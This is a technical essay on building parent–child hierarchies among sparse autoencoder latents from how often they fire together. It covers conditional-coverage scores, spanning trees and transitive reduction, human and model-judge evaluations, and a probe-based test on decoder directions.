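# Inferring parent–child relations between sparse autoencoder latents from how they fire together

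## Sparse dictionaries and what it means for one latent to imply another

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what happens inside trained networks, use SAEs to break activations into pieces that a person can read. One latent might respond to dogs and another to animals in general, but nothing in the trained SAE connects the two. Since 2023, several groups have tried to recover such connections after training by looking at which latents respond together. If the animal latent responds almost every time the dog latent does, they draw an arrow from "animal" to "dog".

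### What an SAE computes

Single neurons make poor units of analysis. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition: a network represents more properties than it has neurons, by giving each property its own direction across many neurons at once. A feature, in this sense, is a property that the network itself represents. A latent is the SAE's approximation to a feature, and it may track the feature well or badly. (Most papers use "feature" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion when the question is whether the two match.)

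An SAE has two layers. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes one number per latent,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder vector, $b_i$ is a bias, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder holds a direction $d_i$ for each latent and adds these directions up, weighted by the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

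Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$, but it must also limit how many latents are active. Otherwise the SAE could use thousands of them on every input, and they would not be readable. The older method is an L1 penalty. With decoder directions of unit length, the loss is $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also pushes activations below their true values, an effect called shrinkage. To avoid this, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, with values of $k$ from 16 to 128. Under either method, training favours a general latent firing alongside a specific one only if it improves the reconstruction enough to justify the added L1 penalty or the use of one of the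 $k$ slots.

A latent fires when its activation exceeds a set threshold, usually zero, and its firing rate is the share of inputs on which it fires. This definition records whether a latent responds to each input but discards how strongly it responds. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. With a threshold of zero, all of these count equally as firings.

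### From long lists to split latents

Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). A person can therefore read through the latents active on a single token, but not the whole dictionary.

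These dictionaries are flat, meaning that training builds in no relations among the latents. In one of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, and a reader who finds one has no pointer to the others. Flat dictionaries also make intervention harder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who wants to push a model towards or away from a broad concept has to identify many latents and adjust them all at once.

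Feature splitting suggested that latents form a hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same network and compared how they represented base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64. The middle one had three, which together seemed to cover the same text. One responded more to letters, one responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The largest dictionary had many more. Latents can also split along a distinction as simple as letter case. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B model had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

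Researchers disagree about what splitting means. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is some ideal set of very specific features, and that a small dictionary summarizes it. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats splitting as direct evidence of a hierarchy inside the model, where much earlier work had treated it as a defect. This inference has a gap, because splitting relates latents in *different* dictionaries. A parent–child edge within one dictionary requires the general latent to remain alongside the specific ones, which splitting doesn't guarantee. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, for example, three specific latents have replaced the general base64 latent, so they have no parent there. O'Neill and colleagues therefore distinguish splitting from feature families, which are groups inside a single SAE with one frequently active parent and several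 rarer children.

### Implication

A hierarchy between features is usually defined by logical implication. Chanin and colleagues call $f_1$ the parent and $f_2$ the child if $f_2 \Rightarrow f_1$, meaning that the parent must fire every time the child fires. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) compare this to inheritance in object-oriented programming, where an object of a specialised class is also an object of the general class. Grandien and colleagues add that the parent should stand for the more general property, and they require only that the implication typically holds. This weaker requirement is reasonable because one can be sure that an image contains a racket without knowing whether the sport is tennis or squash.

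The arrow can stand for three different claims. The first is that every dog is an animal, which is a fact about the world. The second is that a network represents "animal" whenever it represents "dog". This is a claim about the network, and training does not guarantee it. The third is that the SAE's "animal" latent fires whenever its "dog" latent does. This is a claim about the SAE, and it is the only one of the three that can be checked directly by counting. The second claim has some independent support. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) takes its design from earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that language models represent a category such as "dog" both as a single direction for whether the category is present and as a small subspace in which different points stand for different breeds.

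### A worked example

Suppose an SAE runs over 1,000,000 tokens. A latent labelled "animal" fires on 20,000 of them, a latent labelled "dog" fires on 2,000, and both fire on 1,900.

| | "dog" fires | "dog" silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" fires | 1,900 | 18,100 | 20,000 |
| "animal" silent | 100 | 979,900 | 980,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Coverage is the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires:

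$$P(\text{animal} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{1{,}900}{2{,}000} = 0.95.$$

The reverse conditional divides the same overlap by the other total:

$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{animal}) = \frac{1{,}900}{20{,}000} = 0.095.$$

"Animal" nearly always fires when "dog" does, but "dog" fires only about one in ten times that "animal" does, because the rest of the text is about cats, horses and so on. A rule with a threshold of 0.9 therefore draws an arrow from "animal" to "dog" but not from "dog" to "animal". An implication graph is the set of all arrows that such a rule produces.

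A symmetric measure of overlap would miss the relation. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens where both fire by the number where at least one does, is 1,900/20,100, about 0.095. Even if "animal" fired on every dog token, the index could not exceed 0.1, because animals come up ten times as often as dogs.

The asymmetry has a simple source. Both conditionals have the same numerator, so their ratio is just the ratio of the two firing rates:

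$$\frac{P(\text{animal} \mid \text{dog})}{P(\text{dog} \mid \text{animal})} = \frac{20{,}000}{2{,}000} = 10.$$

Co-firing determines whether there is an edge between two latents, and their firing rates determine its direction. O'Neill and colleagues explicitly direct every edge from the more frequently active latent to the rarer one. But frequency is only a proxy for generality of meaning, so the more common latent in a linked pair is always made the parent, whether or not the rarer one is a special case of it.

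The 100 tokens on which "dog" fires alone break the strict implication. Because of such exceptions, every method in practice uses a threshold below 1. Some of these tokens might be harmless noise, such as a "hot dog" on a menu. Others might come from feature absorption, in which the specific latent takes over the general one's contribution, so the general one doesn't fire.

### Kinds, parts and companions

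The table does not depend on the labels. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, apply a conditional-firing rule to an SAE trained on images, and they give "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" as two possible children of "turtle". A leatherback is a kind of turtle, and a shell is a part of one. Their definition of a child deliberately includes both relations, as does that of Grandien and colleagues, who count a tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis. This is reasonable for a map of related concepts, but it limits what a reader can conclude from an edge, because facts about turtles in general apply to leatherbacks and very few of them apply to shells.

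Mere association can produce the same numbers. Suppose the table counted images instead of tokens, with rows labelled "field" and columns labelled "cow". A collection in which most cows stand in fields could then give a coverage of 0.95, even though a cow is neither a kind of field nor a part of one. Wittenmayer and colleagues use this pair to argue for counting firings on small patches of an image, since a patch showing a cow usually doesn't also show a field. The unit of counting matters for text too. O'Neill and colleagues worked with embeddings of whole paper abstracts, and one abstract can cover several topics that merely occur together.

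Associations that the underlying network has learned remain even when the units are smaller. In SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions, Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" latent whose descendants include swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look little alike but share an English word. In another of their hierarchies, angels appear among the birds, probably because both have wings.

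It can also be unclear whether an association comes from the dataset or the model, because activations reflect both the dataset and what the model does with it, as Bricken and colleagues note. They tested how far the dataset alone could explain their latents by randomly shuffling their network's weights and training an SAE on the result. This SAE had many single-token latents and others they could not interpret, and they concluded that training gives a network richer structure than the token statistics contain. Their result is fair evidence about individual latents but not about edges, because a coverage of 0.95 between two good latents can still reflect the corpus rather than the model.

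### Why the result is not a tree

Strict implication cannot form a loop among latents that fire on different inputs. If A implies B and B implies A, the two fire on exactly the same inputs and can be treated as one latent. Loops become possible when implication only has to hold above a threshold. For example, if two near-duplicates each fire on 2,000 tokens and overlap on 1,900, each covers the other at 0.95, and a threshold alone would produce edges in both directions. Directing every edge from the latent with the higher firing rate to the one with the lower rate prevents this. The firing rate then falls at every step, so no path can return to its start, and the result is a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

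With a threshold, the relation is also no longer transitive. Suppose the example includes a "poodle" latent that fires on 200 tokens, 190 of them shared with "dog". The links from "animal" to "dog" and from "dog" to "poodle" both have a coverage of 0.95. But the 100 tokens on which "dog" fires without "animal" could all be poodle tokens, and "animal" could also fail to fire on the ten poodle tokens that "dog" misses. "Animal" would then fire on only 90 of the 200 poodle tokens, a coverage of 0.45. A parent that misses only a small fraction of a large child's tokens can therefore lose its link to a small grandchild. When the direct edge from "animal" to "poodle" does pass the threshold, it adds little to the path through "dog", and Grandien and colleagues delete such edges in a step called transitive reduction.

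A tree also requires each latent to have at most one parent, and implication gives no reason to expect this. A latent for "the" in machine-learning papers is a special case of both "the" and machine-learning text. Bricken and colleagues found many of these token-in-context latents. When they traced latents from smaller dictionaries to larger ones, they found a pattern more complex than a tree, in which latents merged as well as split.

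The graphs that Grandien and colleagues built from firing data support this. For an ordinary TopK SAE on CLIP, the average graph had 2,120 latents and 3,011 edges after transitive reduction. If each latent had at most one parent, there could be no more than 2,119 edges, so at least 890 of the edges link a latent to a second or later parent. The edge count doesn't show how many of these extra parents are genuine. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that forcing a single parent on such a latent leaves out part of what it depends on, but they also warn that adding edges pair by pair lets in spurious parents. Trees remain popular because they are easy to browse and train. Luo and colleagues allow each latent only one parent, and leave the worst-matching 20% of candidate children without any.

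Researchers take four main views of what a parent–child edge requires. O'Neill and colleagues and Wittenmayer and colleagues rely on conditional firing alone. Cao and colleagues consider coverage necessary but insufficient, and also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to point towards the child's concept. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* looks for dependence between two latents that remains after accounting for all the others. Luo and colleagues build in the hierarchy during training, as does the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues. These views differ on how much co-firing to attribute to chance and shared context, where to set the thresholds, and how to handle absorption, which can stop a parent from firing on inputs where its child fires.

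## Building a hierarchy from conditional firing alone

The simplest way to build a hierarchy uses only a record of which latents fired on which inputs. It requires no predefined taxonomy, and it works on any published dictionary because the SAE doesn't need retraining.

Some earlier work on vision models started from a ready-made hierarchy of concepts or asked a language model to arrange the concepts. Wittenmayer and colleagues object that such a hierarchy may not match the structure in the data or the model's reasoning, and they argue that inferring the hierarchy from co-firing avoids this mismatch. In their graph, the "military vehicle" latent has two parents, "motor car" and "military service", whereas a hand-made tree of vehicles would probably include only the first. Their "electricity" latent has "solar panel" and "charging" among its children, although these share no visual pattern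 with the images on which "electricity" fires most strongly.

A similar argument applies to hierarchies built in during training. Grandien and colleagues grant that training constraints can guarantee some properties a hierarchy should have, but point out that a graph built afterwards adapts more flexibly to what the SAE has learned. One of the trained hierarchies they compare gives every parent exactly 16 children, but concepts probably don't come in such regular groups.

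### A rule from text retrieval

The rule is much older than its use on SAEs. Sanderson and Croft (1999), in *Deriving concept hierarchies from text*, wanted to arrange the words in a set of documents as menus that run from general to specific, without any training data. They began by defining a term $x$ as subsuming a term $y$ if

$$P(x \mid y) = 1, \qquad P(y \mid x) < 1,$$

where $P(x \mid y)$ is the share of the documents containing $y$ that also contain $x$. This is strict implication, with words in place of latents and documents in place of tokens. Sanderson and Croft noticed that many pairs narrowly failed because a few documents contained $y$ without $x$, so they relaxed the first condition to $P(x \mid y) \geq 0.8$. They picked 0.8 by looking informally at pairs of terms.

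After this change, near-duplicates can meet both conditions in both directions, so document frequency determines which term is the parent, as firing rate does for latents. Sanderson and Croft took the idea of using document frequency this way from Forsyth and Rada. They also allowed a term to have more than one parent.

For each search query, they took the 500 top-ranked documents, extracted about 2,420 words and phrases, and found around 200 subsumption pairs. In the hierarchy for a query about electric cars, the part under "pollution" looked promising to them, but the link between "average fuel economy standard" and "electric vehicles" looked less sensible. Those two phrases may share documents only because both belong in articles about cars and the environment.

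Sanderson and Croft worked with the results of a single query because words are ambiguous, and they expected a word to keep one meaning within documents on one topic. A good latent already has one meaning, so in this respect the rule should suit latents better than it suits words.

### Scoring a pair of latents

O'Neill and colleagues start from plain counts. Let $A_{ik}$ be 1 if latent $i$ fires on abstract $k$ and 0 otherwise. The number of abstracts on which latents $i$ and $j$ both fire is

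$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} A_{jk},$$

and they divide this by how often latent $i$ fires:

$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \epsilon}, \qquad f_i = \sum_k A_{ik}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero, so the score is essentially $P(j \text{ fires} \mid i \text{ fires})$. Each pair of latents has two scores, depending on which latent is $i$. In the earlier example, the score for "animal" and "dog" is 0.95 when $i$ is "dog" and 0.095 when $i$ is "animal".

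O'Neill and colleagues discard every score below 0.1. This threshold is very loose if an edge is meant to show that the parent fires whenever the child does, because a candidate parent could pass it while being inactive on nearly nine-tenths of the child's firings. They rely on a later step to select the strong links.

Wittenmayer and colleagues use a score closer to coverage, but they give more weight to inputs on which the child fires strongly. For a candidate parent $p$ and child $c$, the score is

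$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}} f_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ fires}} f_c(x)},$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the child's activation on input $x$. Suppose "dog" has an average activation of 1 on the 1,900 tokens that it shares with "animal". If its average on the other 100 tokens is only 0.2, the weighted score is 1,900/1,920, about 0.99. If its average there is 3, the score is 1,900/2,200, about 0.86. Plain coverage is 0.95 in both cases. The weighting makes sense if weak firings are mostly noise, which is often how they look. It hurts when the parent goes silent exactly where the child is strongest.

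Each input $x$ is one patch of an image, which Wittenmayer and colleagues divide into a 14 by 14 grid. Their SAE activates 12 latents per patch on average. Counting by patch keeps "field" from becoming the parent of "cow", but it still links parts to wholes. A "motor car" latent fires on the patches that show wheels, so "alloy wheels" sits below it in the hierarchy, and "rim" sits below "alloy wheels".

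They set the threshold at 0.75 after looking through the resulting hierarchies and choosing the lowest value that avoided spurious children, much as Sanderson and Croft had done with words. They do not use firing rates to direct edges, so the formula allows a loop between two near-duplicate latents, and they describe the result as "typically" a directed acyclic graph.

Masked cosine similarity (MCS) uses the strengths of both latents. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, trace it to Bricken and colleagues, who used it to find latents that respond to the same data. One lists the activations of both latents on the inputs where a chosen latent fires, ignores all other inputs, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. With the child as the chosen latent,

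$$\text{MCS}_c(p, c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\ f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)\, f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x:\ f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{x:\ f_c(x) > 0} f_c(x)^2}}.$$

If every activation in the example equalled 1, the cosine between "animal" and "dog" without the mask would be $1{,}900/\sqrt{20{,}000 \times 2{,}000}$, or 0.30. It is low because "animal" fires so often without "dog". Restricting the lists to tokens where "dog" fires raises it to $\sqrt{0.95}$, about 0.97, while restricting them to tokens where "animal" fires gives $\sqrt{0.095}$, about 0.31. So for equal activations, MCS is the square root of the conditional probability and keeps the asymmetry needed to build a hierarchy.

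Real activations vary in strength, and MCS falls when the parent's and child's strengths don't rise and fall together. Suppose the parent fires on all of the child's tokens, with strength 3 on the half where the child's strength is 1, and strength 1 on the half where the child's is 3. Coverage is 1, but MCS is only 0.6. Whether this should count against an edge is debatable, since the child's firing still implies the parent's on every token.

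Bussmann and Leask found that MCS correlates highly with the cosine between decoder directions for similar latents, and they switched to the decoder cosine because it takes much less compute. That was reasonable for matching latents across SAEs of different sizes, but the decoder cosine would not work as a replacement within one dictionary. It is the same in either order, so it cannot show which latent is the parent, and a parent and child may not be similar enough for the correlation to apply.

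### From scores to a graph

Thresholding the scores already gives a graph, and Wittenmayer and colleagues stop there. The other recipes clean it up.

O'Neill and colleagues first choose which latents to include. One language model labels each latent after reading abstracts on which it does and doesn't fire, and another uses the label to predict whether the latent fires on new abstracts. They keep only latents with accurate predictions, meaning an F1 score and a correlation of at least 0.8. The method therefore uses labels to select latents, but not to draw edges.

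They then build a maximum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the greatest total strength that contains no loops. Each link becomes an arrow from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less. A family consists of a root, meaning a latent with no incoming arrow, and every latent that can be reached from it by following the arrows. They then delete the parents and rebuild the tree, for three rounds in total, which reveals smaller families that overlap with the earlier ones. Two families that share more than 60% of their combined members count as duplicates.

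The spanning tree makes up for the loose cut, but it can discard the wrong link. Suppose link strength is measured by coverage, and "animal" covers "dog" at 0.95, "pet" covers "dog" at 0.92, and "animal" covers "pet" at 0.90. The three links form a loop, so the tree drops the weakest, between "animal" and "pet". "Dog" then has two parents that are not linked to each other. Transitive reduction would instead remove the arrow from "animal" to "dog", because the path through "pet" already implies it, leaving the order from "animal" to "pet" to "dog" intact.

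Grandien and colleagues use transitive reduction, as the last step of a longer procedure:

1. Run the SAE on 500,000 images and drop every latent that fires on fewer than 20 of them.
2. Compute the weighted score of Wittenmayer and colleagues for each remaining pair, and draw an edge where it reaches 0.9.
3. Keep each root that has at least five descendants, along with those descendants, and delete all other latents.
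4. Delete any latent whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary, which here means at least 308 children.
5. Remove every edge that a longer path already implies.

The minimum of 20 firings is meant to exclude rare latents, whose conditional probabilities are unreliable, but it is still quite permissive. If a latent fires 20 times and its candidate parent also fires on 18 of those occasions, the measured coverage is 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.70 to 0.97.

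Steps 3 and 4 remove what Grandien and colleagues regard as noise. In their experience, small isolated groups usually have no clear meaning, and latents with hundreds of children are often active on almost everything. A latent that always fires has a coverage of 1 for every other latent, so it would become the parent of all of them. Both steps filter by size rather than content, so a meaningful concept with three children and no other relatives is removed too.

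They applied this procedure mainly to embeddings of whole images, which lack the protection that patches provide. The stricter cut makes up for this only partly. A "field" latent that fires on 95% of the images where "cow" fires becomes the parent of "cow" whether the cut is 0.75 or 0.9.

### Families among scientific abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues tested their method on about 272,000 abstracts in astronomy and 153,000 in computer science, with three SAEs for each field. They measured how often children fire with their parent relative to how often they fire with one another. In a clean hierarchy this ratio should be high, because a paper about one kind of galaxy concerns galaxies but usually not the other kinds. They also asked a language model to describe each family as a whole and to predict from the description which abstracts belong to it. A family counts as clean if the predictions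 meet the same standard used for single latents.

| Abstracts | Active latents per abstract | Dictionary size | Median family size | Median parent–child ratio | Share of latents in clean families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 16 | 3,072 | 6 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 32 | 6,144 | 6 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Computer science | 16 | 3,072 | 5 | 2.44 | 23% |
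| Computer science | 32 | 6,144 | 5 | 3.50 | 30% |
| Computer science | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 1.22 | 41% |

The astronomy families fit the expected pattern. In the two smaller SAEs, children fire with their parent about 11 times as often as with each other, although some of that would happen by chance, since a parent that fires often will coincide more with every other latent. The computer science families fit much less well. In the largest SAE the ratio is barely above 1, even though that SAE has the highest share of latents in clean families. A language model can evidently find a good description for a group of latents whose firing shows almost no hierarchy, so passing the label test is weak evidence for a parent–child relation.

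Latents that fire together may be related in some way other than as parent and child. A reader commenting on the post by Bussmann and Leask distinguishes two cases in which a general latent splits into three specific ones in a larger SAE. If the three rarely fire together, they are alternatives, like three species in one genus. If inputs usually activate a mixture of them, they jointly describe a space, as red, green and blue do for colours. *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (Clarke et al., 2024) studies the second case, using undirected graphs of co-occurring latents to look for interpretable subspaces. These graphs don't show which latent is more general. A subspace may describe a group with a parent–child ratio near 1 better than a hierarchy does.

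O'Neill and colleagues also tested the families in search by turning latents up or down in a query's embedding and having a language model guess from the new results what had changed. Adjusting a whole family worked about as well as adjusting one latent. Adjusting families worked better than having a language model rewrite the query only when the aim was to remove a topic. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that removing a topic means suppressing all its special cases, while adding one doesn't require every special case to be present. This seems right, and it supports the idea that families collect the special cases of a topic, though an undirected cluster might work just as well.

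### The graph of a flat dictionary

Wittenmayer and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, whose training encourages general latents to survive. They write that flat TopK SAEs fundamentally lack the ability to extract semantic hierarchies. They compare SAE types on image tasks and on the quality of individual latents, but they include no graphs from flat SAEs. Grandien and colleagues did build such graphs, and they conclude that the flat TopK SAE already has latents that can form a meaningful hierarchy.

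The CLIP graph is shallow, closer to a two-level index than to a deep taxonomy, with only about 80 latents at the third level or below. It contains 2,120 latents, about a third of the dictionary's 6,144, and its 3,011 edges start from only 225 parents, which have 13 children each on average. A latent may be missing because it fires too rarely, has no partner at 0.9, or belongs to a group that step 3 deletes, so absence from the graph is poor evidence that a concept stands alone.

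Three training runs produced graphs of very similar size. Grandien and colleagues take this as a sign that the structure does not depend on the details of training, but similar counts don't show that the same concepts are linked each time. Changing the vision model affects graph size much more. With DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, the same method gives only 833 latents and 1,075 edges.

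To check whether the arrows point from general to specific, Grandien and colleagues needed a measure of generality other than firing rate. They used the monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity between the images on which a latent fires, weighted by how strongly it fires on them:

$$s_m(i) = \frac{\sum_{x,y} \tilde{f}_i(x)\, \tilde{f}_i(y)\, \text{sim}(e(x), e(y))}{\sum_{x,y} \tilde{f}_i(x)\, \tilde{f}_i(y)}.$$

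Here $\tilde{f}_i$ is the latent's activation rescaled between 0 and 1, $e(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, and sim is cosine similarity. A "dog" latent should score higher than an "animal" latent because pictures of dogs resemble each other more than pictures of animals do. An edge passes the abstractness test if the parent's score is lower than the child's. Random edges would pass half the time. A separate score measures how similar the children of one parent are to each other. The average similarity between latents in this SAE, regardless of parent, is 0.605.

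Grandien and colleagues describe the flat SAE's results on both tests as strong. They ran the tests on a separate set of 500,000 images, so coincidences in the images used to draw the edges could not inflate the results. The abstractness result is more valuable, because firing rate alone might have put a common but narrow latent above a rare but broad one. However, abstractness and firing rate aren't fully independent, because a latent that fires on more images is more likely to fire on varied ones, whatever it means.

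The tests also depend on which concepts the vision model represents as similar. A measure that uses CLIP's own embeddings can rate the swimming pools and billiards under "pool" as similar. In a better example from the same SAE, a "birds" latent has "chickens" below it, which divides further into hens, roosters and eggs. This SAE has nested sparsity levels, and a flat one may produce fewer chains of this length. Grandien and colleagues also found groups whose members merely happen to fire together, and latents with no consistent concept.

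A further measure is how often at least one child fires when its parent does. In the flat SAE, this rarely happens. High coverage doesn't prevent this, because coverage only concerns inputs where the child fires. In the earlier table, "animal" fires on 18,100 tokens without "dog", so other children would have to fire on those tokens. A user who browses this graph from the top down will often find a general latent active on an image with no active latent below it to show which special case is present. The strengths of parents and children also match poorly, which Grandien and colleagues attribute to absorption.

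### Asking people and models about the edges

Wittenmayer and colleagues paid Amazon Mechanical Turk raters to evaluate their latents and edges, with five raters per question. In one task, 908 of the 1,000 questions showed the five images on which a latent fires most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted. The other 92 were controls with a random mixture of images. The raters judged more than half of the concepts to be mostly or completely consistent. Consistency matters for the graph because an edge between two incoherent latents is meaningless.

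In another task, raters scored how well two concepts were related on a scale from 1 to 5. The task included 990 edges from the graph and 110 random pairs, with three images for each latent. Raters scored most of the edges as "mostly" or "fully" related.

This is good evidence that the method finds related concepts, but little evidence that it finds hierarchy. "How related are these?" has the same answer in both directions, and a rater could reasonably give "field" and "cow" a high score. The comparison with random pairs is also weaker than it looks. Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded anyone who scored a random pair above 3, because they had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random. That is a sensible quality check, but it guarantees low scores for the random pairs.

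They found a more practical sign that the edges carry information when they named each latent after the word whose CLIP embedding lies closest to its decoder direction. For one specific latent, this gave "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. After they added the direction of its parent, "Potatoes", the closest match became "Baked Potato". In a Matryoshka SAE, the specific latents encode what the general ones leave out, so adding the parent restores the missing part. The new match shows that this edge connects the right two latents, but a flat dictionary isn't trained to split information between general and specific latents in this way.

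For direction, they turned to an automated judge. They showed GPT-5.5 the five strongest images for each latent in 1,000 edges and asked whether both concepts were coherent, and if so, which was the child. A child could be either a special case or a part. The reported accuracy is 79.79%, but this is a share of a much smaller group:

| Outcome | Edges |
|---|---|
| At least one latent not coherent | 273 |
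| Both coherent, no clear parent | 351 |
| Clear parent, same direction as the graph | 300 |
| Clear parent, opposite direction | 76 |

When the judge chose a direction, it agreed with the graph four times out of five, well above the one in two expected from guessing. It found no clear parent in 351 edges, nearly half of those that join two coherent latents. Some of these may be mere associations. Others may be real parent–child edges that five images are too few to show, since an "animal" latent whose five strongest images all show dogs would look no more general than a "dog" latent.

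## Requiring the parent's direction to match the child's concept

Grandien and colleagues concede that conditional firing captures only one of their requirements for a hierarchy. Cao and colleagues object more strongly. They accept that a parent must fire whenever its child does, but argue that a latent can meet this condition perfectly and still be unrelated to the child. They therefore also compare decoder directions, which firing records don't include.

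### Parents with unrelated children

Most of their SAEs have 24,576 latents and were trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. In one of these SAEs, latent 3098 fires on about 20% of the test tokens. Its decoder direction lies close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that SAEs consistently learn two latents pointing opposite ways along this component. Such latents are hard to interpret, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE does not get rid of them.

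Cao and colleagues found no meaning in the tokens on which latent 3098 fires. Yet its coverage is 1 for most of the interpretable latents they considered as its children. A coverage rule would make it the parent of all those latents, although it has no concept that they could be special cases of.

Besides density, weak firing can also produce false parent–child pairs. In another SAE, latent 1343 fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Measured by coverage, it has three children. Latent 7487 represents "Monday" and latent 12625 responds to another special case of time, but latent 15275 fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent also fires weakly on those political words, which is enough for a coverage of 1 when the firing threshold is zero.

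Both examples come from Tree SAEs, a design by Cao and colleagues in which a child cannot fire unless its assigned parent does. This gating can produce perfect coverage by itself, so the examples are weak evidence about flat dictionaries. A similar failure occurs without gating in a Matryoshka SAE, where latent 1605 covers two others at about 0.98 but shares its meaning with only one of them. Coverage does better in the example from a flat TopK SAE, where latent 451 covers five others at more than 0.98 and all five are related to it.

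Simpler methods than a directional test may also fix these failures. Grandien and colleagues already delete latents with too many children, which would probably remove latent 3098, and a higher firing threshold might separate the political latent from the time latent. A directional test is most useful for the spurious pairs that these filters miss.

### Comparing both latents with a probe

Cao and colleagues call their additional requirement the reconstruction condition. For a parent $p$ and child $c$ whose decoder directions $d_p$ and $d_c$ have unit length, the score is

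$$S_{\text{res}}(p, c) = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\ d_c^* \cdot d_p\right),$$

where $d_c^*$ is a unit vector for the child's true concept. Each product is a cosine. Taking the smaller one means that both latents must point towards the child's concept, so a strong match for the child cannot make up for a poor match for the parent. The idea is that the parent supplies the broad part of the concept and the child refines it.

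To estimate $d_c^*$, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's activations. The probe learns to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and its weights serve as the concept's direction. They adapted this method from Chanin and colleagues, who trained probes to recognise the first letter of a word.

The condition gives the desired answer in both case studies. Cao and colleagues trained probes for the ten latents that latent 3098 covers best. Latent 3098's direction matched all ten probes poorly, ranking only within the top 20,000 of the dictionary's 24,576 latents. The time latent was among the best matches for the probes of its two genuine children, but it matched the political probe much less well.

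Ordinary SAE training gives no assurance that a covering latent will pass. In a simplified model with one parent and one child, Cao and colleagues write $S_p$ and $S_c$ for the two cosines in the score and $k$ for the cosine between the two decoder directions. Once the activations have adjusted, the reconstruction loss is approximately

$$1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2 + 2kS_pS_c.$$

If $k$ is near zero, the loss reaches its minimum wherever $S_p^2 + S_c^2 = 1$. This includes $S_c = 1$ and $S_p = 0$, where the child carries the whole concept and the parent contributes nothing. Tree SAEs use a different loss meant to rule this out.

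### Why coverage and direction are both needed

The broadest evidence for the condition comes from flat TopK SAEs at several levels of sparsity. Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from each SAE and ranked the 20 latents each parent covered best. At every level of sparsity, pairs with higher coverage also matched the probe better on average. They conclude that genuine hierarchical pairs tend to satisfy the condition naturally.

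This agreement is reassuring, but it cannot show which measure to trust when the two disagree. Some of the agreement would also arise whatever the two latents mean. A parent that fires on all of a child's tokens adds its direction to the reconstruction of each one. The average activation on those tokens then tends to differ from the average elsewhere partly along the parent's direction, and a probe can detect this difference.

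In principle, latents' firing patterns and decoder directions are independent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents from SAEs with perfect reconstruction can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and identical firing patterns. Within one dictionary, too, two latents with the same direction might fire on different inputs, and two with perpendicular directions might represent properties that always occur together.

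When Cao and colleagues ranked all latents by how well they matched the "Monday" probe, latent 4002 came second and the time latent third. Latent 4002 fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", and they interpret it as representing numerical prefixes. A rule based on direction alone would therefore wrongly prefer it to the time latent as the parent of "Monday". They suggest that coverage ensures the parent is general enough to include the child, and direction ensures it is specific enough to share the child's meaning.

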